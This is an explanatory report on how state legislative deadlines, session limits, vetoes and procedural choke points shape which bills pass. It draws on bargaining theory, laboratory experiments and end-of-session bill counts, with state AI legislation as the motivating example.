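# Legislative deadlines and procedural choke points in technology policy, and what they mean for state AI laws

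## How a legislative session is timed and where bills can be stopped

A legislative deadline is a date by which a bill must clear some stage of lawmaking or stop there. In an American state legislature, a member introduces a bill in one chamber, a committee examines it, and the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats these steps, and the governor signs or vetoes the bill if both chambers pass it. Most states fit all of this into a session that opens in January and closes a few months later, with other deadlines in between. Unfinished bills and votes pile up before the closing day. In *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting*, Erickson (2018) told Minnesota lawmakers that every legislature has this end-of-session logjam, whether it meets for 60 days or for more than six months. Erickson was speaking for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL),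 an association that serves state lawmakers and their staff.

Deadlines raise four questions. Do they decide which bills pass, or only when? Do they worsen drafting quality, meaning how clear, consistent, error-free and workable a law's text is for those who must apply it? Do they shift influence to lobbyists? Are laws made under them less durable, so that legislatures repeal, postpone or heavily amend them sooner? State laws on technology and AI are a reasonable place to look for answers, because legislatures have passed many since 2018, some in the last days of a session, and have already changed a few.

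How a deadline affects a bill depends on how binding it is. A date that three legislative leaders can move by agreement is much less binding than one in the state constitution.

### How long a session lasts

A session runs from the day a legislature convenes until it adjourns *sine die* (Latin for "without day"), meaning with no date set to return. In a 2017 primer for NCSL, Andrews grouped the states by how they limit session length. The constitution sets the limit in 28 states, statute in five and chamber rules in two. Three states rely on indirect pressure, such as ending legislators' daily allowance after a set number of days. Eleven have no limit, and California combines a constitutional date with dates in its chamber rules.

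New Mexico's legislative sessions are among the shortest in the country, and California's are among the longest. New Mexico's constitution allows 30 calendar days in even-numbered years and 60 in odd ones. Its 2026 session ran from January 20 to February 19, and members could introduce bills only during the first half. California's legislators met from January 5 to September 1, one day past their scheduled close, and could still consider bills from 2025. Political scientists call California's legislature professional because it has long sessions, substantial pay and many staff. New Mexico's legislators had no salary until voters approved one in November 2026 (Hendricks, 2026, *New Mexico lawmakers get a paycheck, governor loses her pocket*).

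A session's length also depends on whether its limit counts calendar days or "legislative days", which NCSL's *Legislative Session Length* defines as days on which a chamber holds a floor session. Georgia allows 40 legislative days, and in 2026 its legislature spread them from January 12 to April 2 by skipping days. A legislature can't extend its session this way under a calendar-day limit.

### One bill in Colorado

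In a hypothetical example, a Colorado representative proposes a bill that would require employers to tell job applicants when an AI system has screened them out. Colorado's constitution gives the legislature 120 calendar days a year. According to the official calendar of the Colorado General Assembly, the 2026 session was scheduled for January 14 to May 13.

The first obstacle came before the session opened. A member may introduce five bills and may request no more than two of them after December 1, so the representative had to decide early that AI deserved one of the five. House members then had until February 13, day 31, to introduce their last bills, and House committees had until March 13 to report them. In many legislatures, a committee chair can kill a bill by never putting it on the agenda. Colorado voters removed that power in 1988 through the GAVEL amendment ("Give a Vote to Every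 Legislator"). The amendment requires committees to consider every bill on its merits and vote on it (King, 2026, *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*), but they can still vote it down.

March 20, day 66, was the crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber to go on to the second. Senate committees then had until April 17 to report House bills, and the full Senate had until April 28, day 105, to pass them. If the Senate changed a bill, the House had to accept the new version or join a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that writes one text for both to vote on. Colorado's calendar sets a conference deadline only for the annual budget and school finance. Any other bill has until adjournment. Colorado doesn't carry bills over to the next session, so a bill unfinished on May 13 was dead, and its sponsor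 would have to use one of five bill slots to reintroduce it the next January.

After both chambers pass a bill, the governor has a signing window in which to sign or veto it. In Colorado, the window is ten days while the legislature sits and thirty days after it adjourns. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. Colorado Senate Republicans' *Understanding the Colorado Veto Process* explains that a governor who receives a bill by day 109 must return any veto by day 119, while the legislature can still override it. No override is possible after adjournment. So a House bill that passed the Senate on day 105, the last permitted day, had to reach the governor within four days to guarantee the legislature a chance to override a veto.

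These dates apply to bills that cost the state little. A bill that gave the attorney general new enforcement work would probably also go to the Appropriations Committee, and bills in that committee on the crossover date are exempt from that deadline and follow a later schedule. The House Appropriations Committee had until May 1 to report such a bill, and the House had until May 6 to pass it. If the House used all that time, the Senate had seven days left. Its subject committee had to act by May 8, its own Appropriations Committee by May 11, and the full Senate had to hold its final vote by May 13.

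Costly bills bunch at the end of a Colorado session partly because the schedule puts them there. Researchers who find more errors in late bills therefore have to rule out the possibility that the schedule held the expensive and complicated bills until the end.

In California, each chamber's appropriations committee places bills above a cost threshold in a suspense file, then passes some and holds the rest at a single hearing. A held bill usually goes no further that year, and the committee does not have to explain its decision.

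Each of these steps is a choke point, where a bill stops unless a particular person or body acts by a set date. The term appears in a *Governing* magazine article in which the political scientist Alex Garlick says last-minute lawmaking empowers "whoever is delaying."

### How common each deadline is

Erickson gave Minnesota lawmakers the share of state legislative chambers that use each of the five most common deadlines. The figures are probably much older than 2018, the year they appear to describe. NCSL's *Bills and Bill Processing*, a survey whose table numbers suggest it dates from 1996, reported counts that give nearly the same percentages when divided by 99, the total number of chambers (every state has two except Nebraska, which has one). Montana Legislature's *Comparing States* (2013) repeated those counts.

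| Deadline for | Chambers in the survey by NCSL | Share of the 91 that answered | Share given by Erickson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing a bill | 73 | 80% | about 75% |
| Committee action | 47 | 52% | about 50% |
| Passage in the first chamber | 47 | 52% | about 50% |
| Passage in the second chamber | 40 | 44% | about 40% |
| Conference committee | 33 | 36% | about 33% |

Eight chambers never answered the survey, and dividing by 99 treats them as having no deadlines, so the older shares are a little low.

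The closest thing to a newer count is a 2026 chart from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for companies and lobbyists. It lists an introduction deadline for 28 of the 46 states that held regular sessions that year, and a crossover date for about 20. The chart covers states rather than chambers and has gaps, such as a blank row for Iowa, which has well-known deadlines called "funnels", so it can't show whether deadlines have become more or less common since the 1990s. It does confirm that introduction deadlines are still more common than crossover dates.

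### Dates that leaders can move and dates they cannot

The legislature's own rules set nearly every date in the Colorado bill's path. Under the text of Joint Rule 23 in LegiSource's *Deadline Schedule* (2011), a bill is deemed lost if it misses a deadline after its committees have voted on it, but its sponsor can ask a Committee on Delayed Bills to waive or extend the deadline. The House committee consists of the Speaker, the majority leader and the minority leader. The Senate has its own committee, and the two can jointly change the whole schedule.

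Legislative leaders have often waived deadlines. Dohr, writing on the blog of the legislature's lawyers, describes how the old schedule called for three-fifths of bills to be introduced by day seven, while from 2020 committees spent the first two weeks hearing from state agencies instead of taking up bills. Many sponsors got extensions. In 2024 the legislature rewrote the schedule and gave each chamber 16 more days to pass its own bills, and requests for extensions fell. A deadline that leaders waive this often is closer to a default than a limit, and leaders can use the waivers to bargain.

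Other states have narrower or less obvious exceptions to their deadlines. Wyoming's Senate needs two-thirds of its elected members to admit a late bill, while in Maine a majority of the Legislative Council is enough. MultiState's guide to when a bill is really dead describes "funnel dodging" in Iowa, where leaders keep a stranded bill alive by sending it to the tax or appropriations committees, which are exempt from the funnel dates. Washington's leaders can exempt a bill by certifying it as necessary to implement the budget. The Nevada Independent's *Indy Explains* reports that a Nevada committee that has missed its date can still pass an "exempt" bill to one of the two money committees. In Iowa, Washington and Nevada, a bill with any plausible link to state spending therefore has a way around the deadlines that a purely regulatory bill may lack.

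Limits on session length are firmer, though how firm depends on where they are written. Alaska's voters set a 90-day limit by statute in 2006, but the 2026 session lasted 121 days.

In 2020 the pandemic interrupted Colorado's legislative session, and the legislature asked the state supreme court whether the days it was absent counted toward the constitutional limit of 120. The justices split four to three, as Pelegrin (2020) explains in *Supreme Court Finds General Assembly "Reasonable" in Counting Only Working Calendar Days*. The majority found "calendar days" ambiguous because the constitution doesn't require the days to be consecutive, and it upheld a legislative rule that counts only working days during a declared public health emergency. The dissenters thought the phrase was plain and objected that only the people can amend the constitution. The majority also warned that a broader rule,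 one that legislators could trigger themselves, might be unconstitutional. The session limit is much harder to extend than a crossover deadline, which three leaders can extend at any time.

### How a bill outlives its deadline

An unfinished bill dies at adjournment in some states, but in others it carries over from the first year of a two-year term to the second, often keeping its place in committee. MultiState's chart shows carryover in 27 states, although the summary above it gives the total as 23. An AI bill that stalls in California in an odd-numbered year can come back the following January, while in Colorado it has to be reintroduced as a new bill.

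Legislatures usually get past a constitutional end date by holding a special session. According to Andrews, only the governor can call one in 15 states, while either the governor or the legislature can in the other 35. Legislators must keep to the subjects normally named in the call, so they can revive a dead AI bill only if whoever issues the call includes AI. In Alaska, the 2026 regular session ended on May 20, a special session on a pipeline project opened the next day, and two more special sessions had followed by late August.

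Legislators can also get around a deadline without changing it. In a gut and amend, they take a bill that has already advanced, delete its contents and insert language on another matter. The new text keeps the bill's place in the process, so it doesn't have to meet the introduction and committee deadlines that the original text met. Members can also introduce a skeleton bill, which is an outline filed in time and filled in later, a practice that 13 chambers reported in NCSL's old survey. Or they can attach the text to a must-pass bill, such as a budget, which few members will vote against because its failure would do so much damage.

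This practice reduces scrutiny. In North Dakota, where people call it "hog housing", a representative told a committee in 2009 that it often leaves citizens "virtually no opportunity" to make their views known, according to minutes of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2009).

Many states limit how far an amendment can change a bill. Since 1876, Colorado's constitution has forbidden amendments that change a bill's original purpose, and Michigan, Mississippi and Washington have similar clauses. According to Erickson, at least three-fourths of chambers have rules requiring amendments to be germane, meaning closely related to the bill. In the Minnesota House, the presiding officer decides what is germane, so the protection depends largely on how strictly that officer applies the rule.

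### What the governor can do with a late bill

Passing a bill late in the session strengthens the governor in most states, because legislators may no longer be in session to respond to a veto. Signing windows vary widely, according to LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*. Indiana's governor has seven days whether or not the legislature is sitting, Illinois's has 60, and Hawaii's window grows from ten days to 45 after adjournment. Some states, including Louisiana and Virginia, hold a veto session to attempt overrides, while Idaho allows no override once the legislature has adjourned. In 2026, Hawaii's governor had until July 15 to deliver vetoes, and according to the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau (2026), legislators had to convene by noon that day to override them.

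In a minority of states, the governor can block a late bill by not signing it, which is called a pocket veto. In Minnesota, an unsigned bill becomes law while the legislature is in session but dies if the governor leaves it unsigned for 14 days after adjournment. Erickson listed 11 states with this power. Ballotpedia's *New Mexico voters will decide whether to eliminate gubernatorial pocket veto power* (2025) lists 13, and LegiScan also lists 13, but with New Jersey and Oregon in place of Maine and New Hampshire. All three lists include New Mexico, where voters abolished the pocket veto in November 2026.

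New York still has it, and its governor often uses the signing window to bargain. The governor agrees to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise specific changes, and the legislature then passes those changes, usually early the next year, in a second law called a chapter amendment.

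## Bargaining theory and laboratory experiments on deadlines

A fixed closing date gives both sides of a bill something to wait for. Negotiators tend to reach agreement only at or just before the last possible moment, and this "deadline effect" also occurs outside politics. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. They also note, without giving a percentage, that unions and employers tend to agree just before the old contract expires. On July 31, 2011, party leaders in Congress agreed to raise the federal debt ceiling, and Congress passed the law on August 2, the day before a threatened default.

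The court figures don't prove that anyone was holding out. A trial date also forces lawyers to finish preparing, so some parties may settle late because they have only just learned how strong their case is.

Late agreement is still hard for the standard theory to explain. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to split a dollar, with no time limit, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains that the second player accepts the first offer. Both players can work out where the bargaining would end, so they agree immediately. A theory of late agreement has to add something to this model.

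### Who makes the last offer

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of bargaining with a deadline. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer keeps nearly everything.

Suppose a state House and Senate can gain 100 between them by passing a bill. If no bill passes, the House still gets 30, perhaps because current law suits its majority fairly well, and the Senate gets nothing. A deal therefore adds 70 to what the chambers would have without one.

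Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and without one the House gets 30 and the Senate gets nothing. On the last evening of the session, the Senate amends the bill and sends it back, too late for any reply except yes or no. The House does better by accepting anything above 30, so the Senate offers slightly more than 30 and keeps almost 70. If the House makes the last offer instead, the Senate accepts a very small share and the House keeps almost 100. When neither chamber can secure the last offer, a common benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution. In a simple case like this one, it gives each side its no-deal payoff plus half of what the deal adds. The deal adds 70, so the House gets 65 and the Senate gets 35.

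| House's payoff if no bill passes | Senate makes the last offer (House / Senate) | House makes the last offer | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| 30 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 | 65 / 35 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |

When the Senate moves last, each point added to the House's no-deal payoff raises the House's share by one point. Under the Nash solution, the increase is half a point. When the House moves last, its share doesn't change because it already takes everything. A better no-deal payoff can hurt when the sides have private information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a seller who is worse off for being able to quit and sell elsewhere, because that option disrupts how slow replies reveal what a buyer is willing to pay.

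The possibility of a special session raises the amount the Senate has to offer, because the House may get another chance to bargain after the regular session ends. Suppose both chambers think there is a 50 percent chance that the governor will call one, that the delay would shrink the total gain to 90, and that the House would make the final offer there. If the House refuses the Senate's offer on the last evening, it gets 90 if there is a special session and 30 if there isn't, which averages 60. The Senate now has to offer 60 instead of 30. If the special session were certain, the Senate would have to offer 90.

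This logic explains the terms of a deal better than its timing. If everyone knows in January that the Senate will move last in May, the Senate can propose 30 in January and the House has no reason to refuse. Explaining a late deal therefore requires a reason why the chambers didn't agree earlier on the result they both foresaw.

### Bluffing and hidden information

One obstacle is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. In a 2013 model by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, a seller makes repeated offers to a buyer who alone knows what the good is worth to them. Buyers who value it highly lose more by waiting, so they accept early. The rest hold out for a lower price, since the seller can't credibly promise to stop cutting it. When the seller can revise the offer almost continuously, some deals happen gradually before the deadline and a cluster happens exactly at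 it, because that is the only time the seller can credibly call a price final.

Some of these talks fail because one chamber doesn't know how well the other would do without a bill. Suppose the Senate thinks there is a three-in-four chance that having no bill is worth 30 to the House and a one-in-four chance that it is worth 60. If the Senate makes a final offer of 60, the House always accepts and the Senate keeps 40. If it offers 30, the House accepts three times in four and the Senate keeps 70, for an average of 52.5. So the Senate offers 30, and a quarter of the time the bill fails, even though both chambers would have been better off with 65 for the House and 35 for the Senate. A House whose true value is 30 also has an incentive to act as though it were 60, and stalling is one way to do that.

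Public commitments can have a similar effect. In a 1993 model by Fershtman and Seidmann, cited by Gneezy and colleagues, negotiators wait for the deadline if a player who has rejected an offer can never later accept a worse one. A legislator who has denounced a compromise at a press conference is in roughly that position.

In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), reasonable players imitate stubborn ones and practice brinkmanship because they aren't sure when the deadline will arrive. If truly stubborn players are very rare and stick to fixed demands, the division approaches the Nash solution regardless of how impatient either side is. In the chambers' case, that division would be 65 to 35, reached only after much posturing.

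### Optimism about the last day

Negotiators may also wait with nothing to hide, if both expect to be in the stronger position at the end. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, build a model around this. They define a side's bargaining power as the probability that it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a given moment, so the two sides' powers always add up to 1. Their measure of optimism, *y*, is the amount by which the two sides' expectations of their own future power exceed that total:

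*y* = (what side 1 expects its own power to be) + (what side 2 expects its own power to be) − 1

If each side expects a three-quarters chance of making the final offer, *y* is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. In the worked example, the House then expects its 30 plus three-quarters of the other 70, or 82.5, and the Senate expects three-quarters of 70, or 52.5. Together they expect 135 from a bill worth 100, so no early offer can satisfy both unless waiting would shrink these payoffs by more than about a quarter. For many bills, waiting shrinks the payoffs by much less, since a law that takes effect next January does so whether it passes in March or May.

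On the last day, the chambers learn which of them has more bargaining power, and they settle. Simsek and Yildiz show that when neither side gets anything without a deal, the loss from such a delay is at most *y*/(1 + *y*) of the total gain, where *y* is the level of optimism. This limit is a third at the level in the example and half at the maximum.

In Simsek and Yildiz's model, overconfidence alone does not produce delay. If the sides are equally overconfident every day and nothing is due to change, they settle at once, because waiting would never show which of them was right. They delay only when they expect a deadline or an election to settle the question. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that from 1947 to 1990 Congress enacted 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. This fits their theory,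 but there could also be a simpler explanation, that members are busy campaigning before an election and new presidents arrive with plans.

The model also applies to special sessions. If a special session is certain, and each chamber expects a three-quarters chance of making the last offer there, the House expects 75 of the remaining 90 and the Senate expects 45. Those shares add up to 120, more than the chambers have to divide, so the regular session ends without a bill and they wait for the next closing date.

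Simsek and Yildiz find that making a deadline's timing uncertain shortens the stalemate before it, because each side expects to compromise more at the end and so has less to gain by waiting. This finding may not apply to crossover dates that legislative leaders can waive. The uncertainty in the model is random, like not knowing when the Treasury will run out of cash, while a waiver is a decision by people who may have a stake in the bill. The reputational model also links uncertain deadlines to brinkmanship, so theory doesn't settle whether legislatures would gain from vaguer dates. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas planned a laboratory test of uncertain deadlines for December 2025 to March 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Bargaining and Deadlines* (2025).

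### What happens in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory demonstration of the deadline effect is a 1988 study by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker. It was part of a series in which, as Crawford describes the method, two people at separate terminals bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning a cash prize. They could send messages and proposals at any time until an on-screen clock ran out. If they hadn't agreed by then, neither got any tickets. Bargaining over chances instead of cash let the researchers set aside differences in how people feel about risk.

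In earlier experiments in the series, one player's prize was typically $5 and the other's $20. Players who knew only their own prize nearly always split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, the $5 player often got more than half, and the average deal fell about halfway between an even split and the 80 tickets that would have equalized their expected winnings. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, most often when they knew enough to appeal to more than one idea of fairness. What players knew therefore strongly affected the terms of agreement but had much less effect, if any, on the timing. Gneezy and colleagues summarize the 1988 result as showing that agreements bunched near the deadline, and that this pattern was far more robust to changes in the set-up than other features of the outcome.

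Gneezy and colleagues then tested whether a deadline also changes how much each side gets. In their experiment, 96 people, mostly Boston-area students, played a game in which a proposer divides 25 tokens with a responder. After each rejection, the proposer must either raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, the responder should in theory keep refusing until offered 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by raising the offer than by quitting. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the final second and offer one token. In some sessions, the proposer could turn to a second responder after giving up on the first.

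| Version of the game | Tokens for the responder in theory | Average offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.3 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.5 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.5 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.6 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.5 |

The deadline shifted the division in the predicted direction, and a shorter deadline shifted it further. But with one responder, the shift was two or three tokens, while theory predicted 23. People reject offers they find insulting even when refusing costs them money. A real House would probably reject an offer of only 30, and a Senate that expected this would offer more.

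The experiment in *Bargaining under Time Pressure* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2015) shows the effect of a shorter deadline most clearly. Pairs of students at a Turkish university played department heads dividing a salary budget. A quiz ranked the two, and they read in the instructions that management had previously paid the better performer twice as much as the other. The better performer could therefore cite precedent to ask for two-thirds, while the other could ask for half. Some pairs had ten minutes to agree and others had 90 seconds, and both players received nothing if they failed.

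In the final version of the analysis, published in 2019, 4 of 89 pairs (4.5%) failed to agree in ten minutes, compared with 22 of 70 (31.4%) in 90 seconds. With 45 seconds, 38% failed. The pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals on average, so most had time to bargain. Their opening proposals were as far apart as those of the other pairs, they conceded no more, and they ran out of time before closing the gap.

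Among pairs that agreed, the better performer's average share was about the same with ten minutes (59%) as with 90 seconds (60%). Equal splits were less likely under the short deadline. The 2015 draft also reported that time pressure made the old two-to-one division more likely, but the published analysis didn't confirm this. A short deadline may therefore favor the side that precedent supports, though the evidence is weak.

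The short deadline also produced more last-moment deals. Half of the agreements in the 90-second group came in the final five seconds, against 31% in the ten-minute group. Five seconds is a much larger share of 90 seconds than of ten minutes, so a fairer comparison is the last tenth of the available time, when 73% and 41% of the agreements came. The 41% is more striking for legislatures, because those pairs had ample time and nearly all of them reached a deal, yet many still left it until the last minute. A longer session might therefore save some bills without ending the logjam, which fits Erickson's remark that every legislature has one, whatever the length of its session.

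Most earlier studies, however, find that time pressure makes people concede more, according to a review in Karagözoğlu and Kocher's draft, and one found that relaxed deadlines can lock negotiators into early impasses. In an ultimatum game by Sutter and colleagues, responders under time pressure rejected about 60% of offers, against 20% without it, but the difference disappeared as players gained experience. Because legislative leaders bargain every year and Karagözoğlu and Kocher's students did so only once, the jump from 4.5% to 31% probably overstates how often haste alone would make a bill fail.

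### From two players to a legislature

The incentive to hold back a concession carries over to legislatures most easily. A committee chair who expects to have more leverage in the final week has the same reason to wait as a player facing a deadline in an experiment. But bargaining can explain delay only for bills that people are bargaining over. If uncontested bills also pile up in the last days, something else must be delaying them, such as the legislative calendar or leaders who hold bills back for their own ends.

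Most of these models and experiments involve two players. A bill needs majorities in two chambers and usually a governor's signature, so more people might be bluffing or overconfident. More players can also strengthen whoever makes the final offer. In the two-responder game with a deadline, accepted offers in the last five rounds averaged only seven of 25 tokens. A sponsor who can find the missing votes in either of two factions has a similar advantage over both.

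Laboratory pairs also don't have to compete with other negotiations for time. In a legislature, hundreds of bills compete for the same hours of floor time, and a bill everyone agrees on can fail because its turn never comes. That makes waiting riskier than the experiments suggest and ought to push some deals earlier. On the other hand, having many bills lets negotiators trade one for another. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler, 2022) found in the laboratory that good agreements on several issues depended on being able to bargain over them as a bundle. Legislators who trade this way have a reason to hold back a finished, undisputed bill until the bill it is being traded for is ready.

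Failure is the worst outcome for everyone in the experiments, but often not in legislation, because somebody likes the status quo, whether that is an existing law or no law. In the worked example, if the House valued having no bill at 110, it would reject any division of 100. It could then kill the bill by delaying, and a deadline would help it do so. Companies that oppose a new AI rule, and the legislators who agree with them, may be in this position, and their stalling can look like hard bargaining to outsiders.

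The experiments are least informative about drafting. A pair of students finishes a deal by accepting a number, so an agreement in the last second is as good as one in the first minute. Legislators who agree in principle still need to write definitions, exemptions, penalties and an effective date, and someone has to check that these are consistent with each other and with existing law. The psychological research that Karagözoğlu and Kocher review suggests that people under time pressure process information faster and more selectively and switch to simpler strategies. A drafter might do the same, for example by copying another state's definition without checking whether it fits, but none of these experiments involved writing a law. In 2011, congressional leaders left themselves two days between the debt-ceiling agreement and the final vote, while state legislators who agree on the last evening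 of a session have a few hours.

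## Counts of bills passed and killed in the final days

The usual estimate, from a 1968 textbook by William Keefe and Morris Ogul, is that as many as 50 percent of a session's successful bills may get final approval in its last week. The passage names no state and gives no data. Nevada Legislature staff quoted it in *Speeding Up Session Workflow*, a paper prepared for the 1983 session, and thought little had changed since. Political scientists were comparing states by the time of Tucker's *Legislative logjams* (1984), a report that led to journal articles in 1985 and 1987. Most recent counts come from newspapers and advocacy groups, and each covers a single state.

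### How much passes at the end

The Illinois legislature passed almost 400 bills in 2026, according to Illinois Policy's *Over 40% of Illinois bills passed in last week of session*. It passed 140 of them in the final week and 21 more after the midnight deadline on May 31, for a combined 161, or about 40% of the total. An even pace over the session's roughly 21 weeks would have been 19 bills a week, and 161 is more than eight times that.

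An even pace is an unrealistic baseline because almost no bill can clear both chambers in January. Even if Illinois could not have passed any bill before the last eight weeks, an even pace would have been 50 bills a week. The 161 late bills are more than three times that.

Illinois Policy is a free-market advocacy group that wants the legislature to change its calendar. Its article gives no source for the counts and no exact total. For 2025, it reports 175 late bills, 20 of them after midnight, but no session total for comparison. The group attributes the 2026 rush partly to House and Senate calendars that gave the chambers too few days in session together. If that is right, some of the delay was unrelated to bargaining.

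New York's figures are more reliable. *Tale of the Tape* (2026), from the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), also an advocacy group, takes its counts from the legislature's own bill-tracking system. Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026) uses the same system and reports the same total of 759 bills passed by both chambers. In June 2026 the Senate passed 724 bills in four days, or 181 a day, compared with about 15 per session day from January to May. The Assembly passed 361 in five days, or 72 a day, compared with about 10 earlier.

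New Mexico's final rush was greater. Governing reported that the legislature had passed 27 bills and resolutions by March 13, 2023, and 387 by adjournment on March 18. In California, 60% of the bills passed in 1989 went through in the session's last ten days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writer's Cramp* (1989).

| Legislature and year | What the count covers | Final stretch | Share passed in it | Multiple of an even pace |
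|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1989 | Bills passed by both chambers | Last 10 days | 60% | about 15 |
| New Mexico, 2023 | Bills and resolutions passed by both chambers | Last 5 days | 93% | about 11 |
| Illinois, 2026 | Bills passed by both chambers | Last week, plus votes after midnight | 40% | about 8 |
| New York Senate, 2026 | Bills passed by the Senate | Last 4 session days | 44% | about 7 |
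| New York Assembly, 2026 | Bills passed by the Assembly | Last 5 session days | 37% | about 5 |

These figures can't be used to rank the states because New Mexico's total includes resolutions, New York's figures cover each chamber separately, and the final stretch ranges from four to ten days. New York's multiples are measured in session days, while the others use calendar time. People also tend to publish counts for sessions with a dramatic finish, so quieter sessions are probably missing.

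Nevada's legislative staff charted the bills enacted each week from 1969 to 1981 and found a marked burst at the end of some sessions and a more moderate peak in others. Nevada's sessions had no fixed end in those years, so a logjam can form without a constitutional closing date. Its size can also vary a good deal between sessions of the same legislature.

### Whether leaders plan the rush

Legislators also pass uncontested bills late, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation. One morning in November 2003, leaders of the US House held a vote on Medicare drug coverage open for nearly three hours until they had a majority, and closed it at 5:53 a.m. Half an hour later, the House easily passed the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email, with support from both parties. The email bill came up at dawn because the House was still in session, not because members had needed all night to agree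 on it.

Keefe and Ogul describe a more deliberate version of this in state legislatures, where leaders stall minor bills until the chamber has voted on the major ones. A member who opposes a major bill knows that their own bill may never advance. Often, most other bills also wait while leaders negotiate the budget. Once it passes, the minor bills go through in a rush.

The best-known statistical test of whether leaders plan such rushes is a study of Congress, which has few fixed deadlines before the end of its two-year term. In *Punctuating the Congressional Agenda*, Yackee (2003) proposed the strategic rush hypothesis, which holds that party leaders schedule votes just before major recesses, such as the August break, to create extra deadlines. Members then have to decide under time pressure, and the majority party gets a record of achievement to campaign on. Yackee analyzed the number of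 roll-call votes with negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than simple chance would produce. Votes bunched before major recesses, more clearly in the House than in the Senate.

Procrastination would also produce a rise before recesses. The bigger rush in the House is better evidence of planning, because House leaders control their schedule fairly tightly, while Senate leaders have to work around filibusters and agreements that need every senator's consent. Procrastination alone would give less reason to expect that difference. Yackee called the evidence preliminary.

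A later study, *Burning the Midnight Oil* (Ardoin and Newmark 2009), compared 192 roll-call votes that Congress took between midnight and 7 a.m. with more than 14,000 other roll calls from 1991 to 2006. In the House, 48% of late-night votes came just before a recess, compared with 11% of other votes. The Senate figures were 27% and 13%. This fits Yackee's hypothesis, but late-night votes were also more common in weeks when Congress voted more often, so some probably happened because there was too much to do, regardless of what leaders had planned.

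In *Timing Their Positions*, Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer (2023) tracked when legislators signed on as cosponsors (formal supporters) of more than 73,000 bills introduced in Texas from 1997 to 2020. On everyday bills, members signed sooner when each party already supplied at least a fifth of the cosponsors. On major bills, they signed sooner when more of their own party had already signed. This is indirect evidence about logjams, because cosponsoring a bill isn't the same as scheduling a final vote on it. It does suggest that bills with broad early support gain more supporters quickly, while members wait to see what others do on divisive ones.

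### Bills that expire without a vote

Far more bills die than pass. Downey (2025) reported in *The Blast* that Texas legislators introduced 8,719 bills in 2025 and that 13.9% reached the governor, the lowest share since at least 1991. About 7,500 bills never reached him. New York legislators introduced 18,964 bills over 2025 and 2026, and both chambers passed 1,615 of them, or 8.5%. Many New York proposals have a companion bill in the other chamber, so the share of distinct proposals that passed is higher, but at most double.

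The calendar doesn't explain all these deaths. Passage rates range from less than 5% in Minnesota and Missouri to more than 60% in Utah and Idaho, according to LexisNexis. Utah's session lasts only 45 days, so a short session doesn't have to mean a low passage rate. Party control matters too. *Describing the Data*, a chapter in an online book about state legislation, puts the failure rate at about three-quarters where one party controls both chambers and near 90% where control is split. Split control doesn't shorten the calendar, so at least some of the additional failures must come from disagreement.

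Utah legislators may still be short of time. In 2018 they requested drafts of a record 1,359 bills and passed 533, two fewer than the year before. Adam Brown, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that this was probably about the most a 45-day session could handle. Brown also found that legislators rarely vote a bill down, apparently because they don't want to vote against friends. Instead, they let leaders kill bills by giving others priority. The records of such a session list hundreds of bills as having run out of time, including some that would have lost a vote.

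New York's 2026 session offers a rough test of how many bills fail for lack of time. The budget was due on April 1, but the legislature didn't finish it until May 27. That left one week for other business, instead of the two months an on-time budget would have allowed, according to NYPIRG's *The 2026 Legislative Session Staggers to a Close* (2026). In WRVO's *New York lawmakers return home after least productive year of Hochul era* (2026), Josh Jensen, a Republican Assembly member, said that bills with bipartisan support might fail because members had to fit "100 pounds of policy and bills into a five-pound period."

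Yet the two chambers passed only 11% fewer bills than in 2025, and 6% fewer than in 2024, the previous election year. Legislators evidently kept passing other bills while they waited, since Reinvent Albany found that they kept up an average pace until May 15 and slowed only after that. The Senate also had to consider a large number of the governor's appointments in the last week, which added to the strain from the late budget. The drop is consistent with some bills, perhaps 50 to 100, failing because time ran out. Those are a tiny part of the thousands that failed, though the count doesn't measure how important they were.

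Individual cases show how hard it is to determine why a bill died. In Missouri, a bill to raise teachers' pay passed the House almost unanimously, then died in the Senate, where filibusters over landfills and sports betting took up the final weeks. That bill clearly seems to have run out of time. The cause is less clear for New York's packaging bill, which never came to a vote even though a majority of Assembly members had signed on as sponsors. The Speaker said it didn't have the votes. Sponsors may have told him in private that they wouldn't vote for it, or he may have wanted a reason to block it, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

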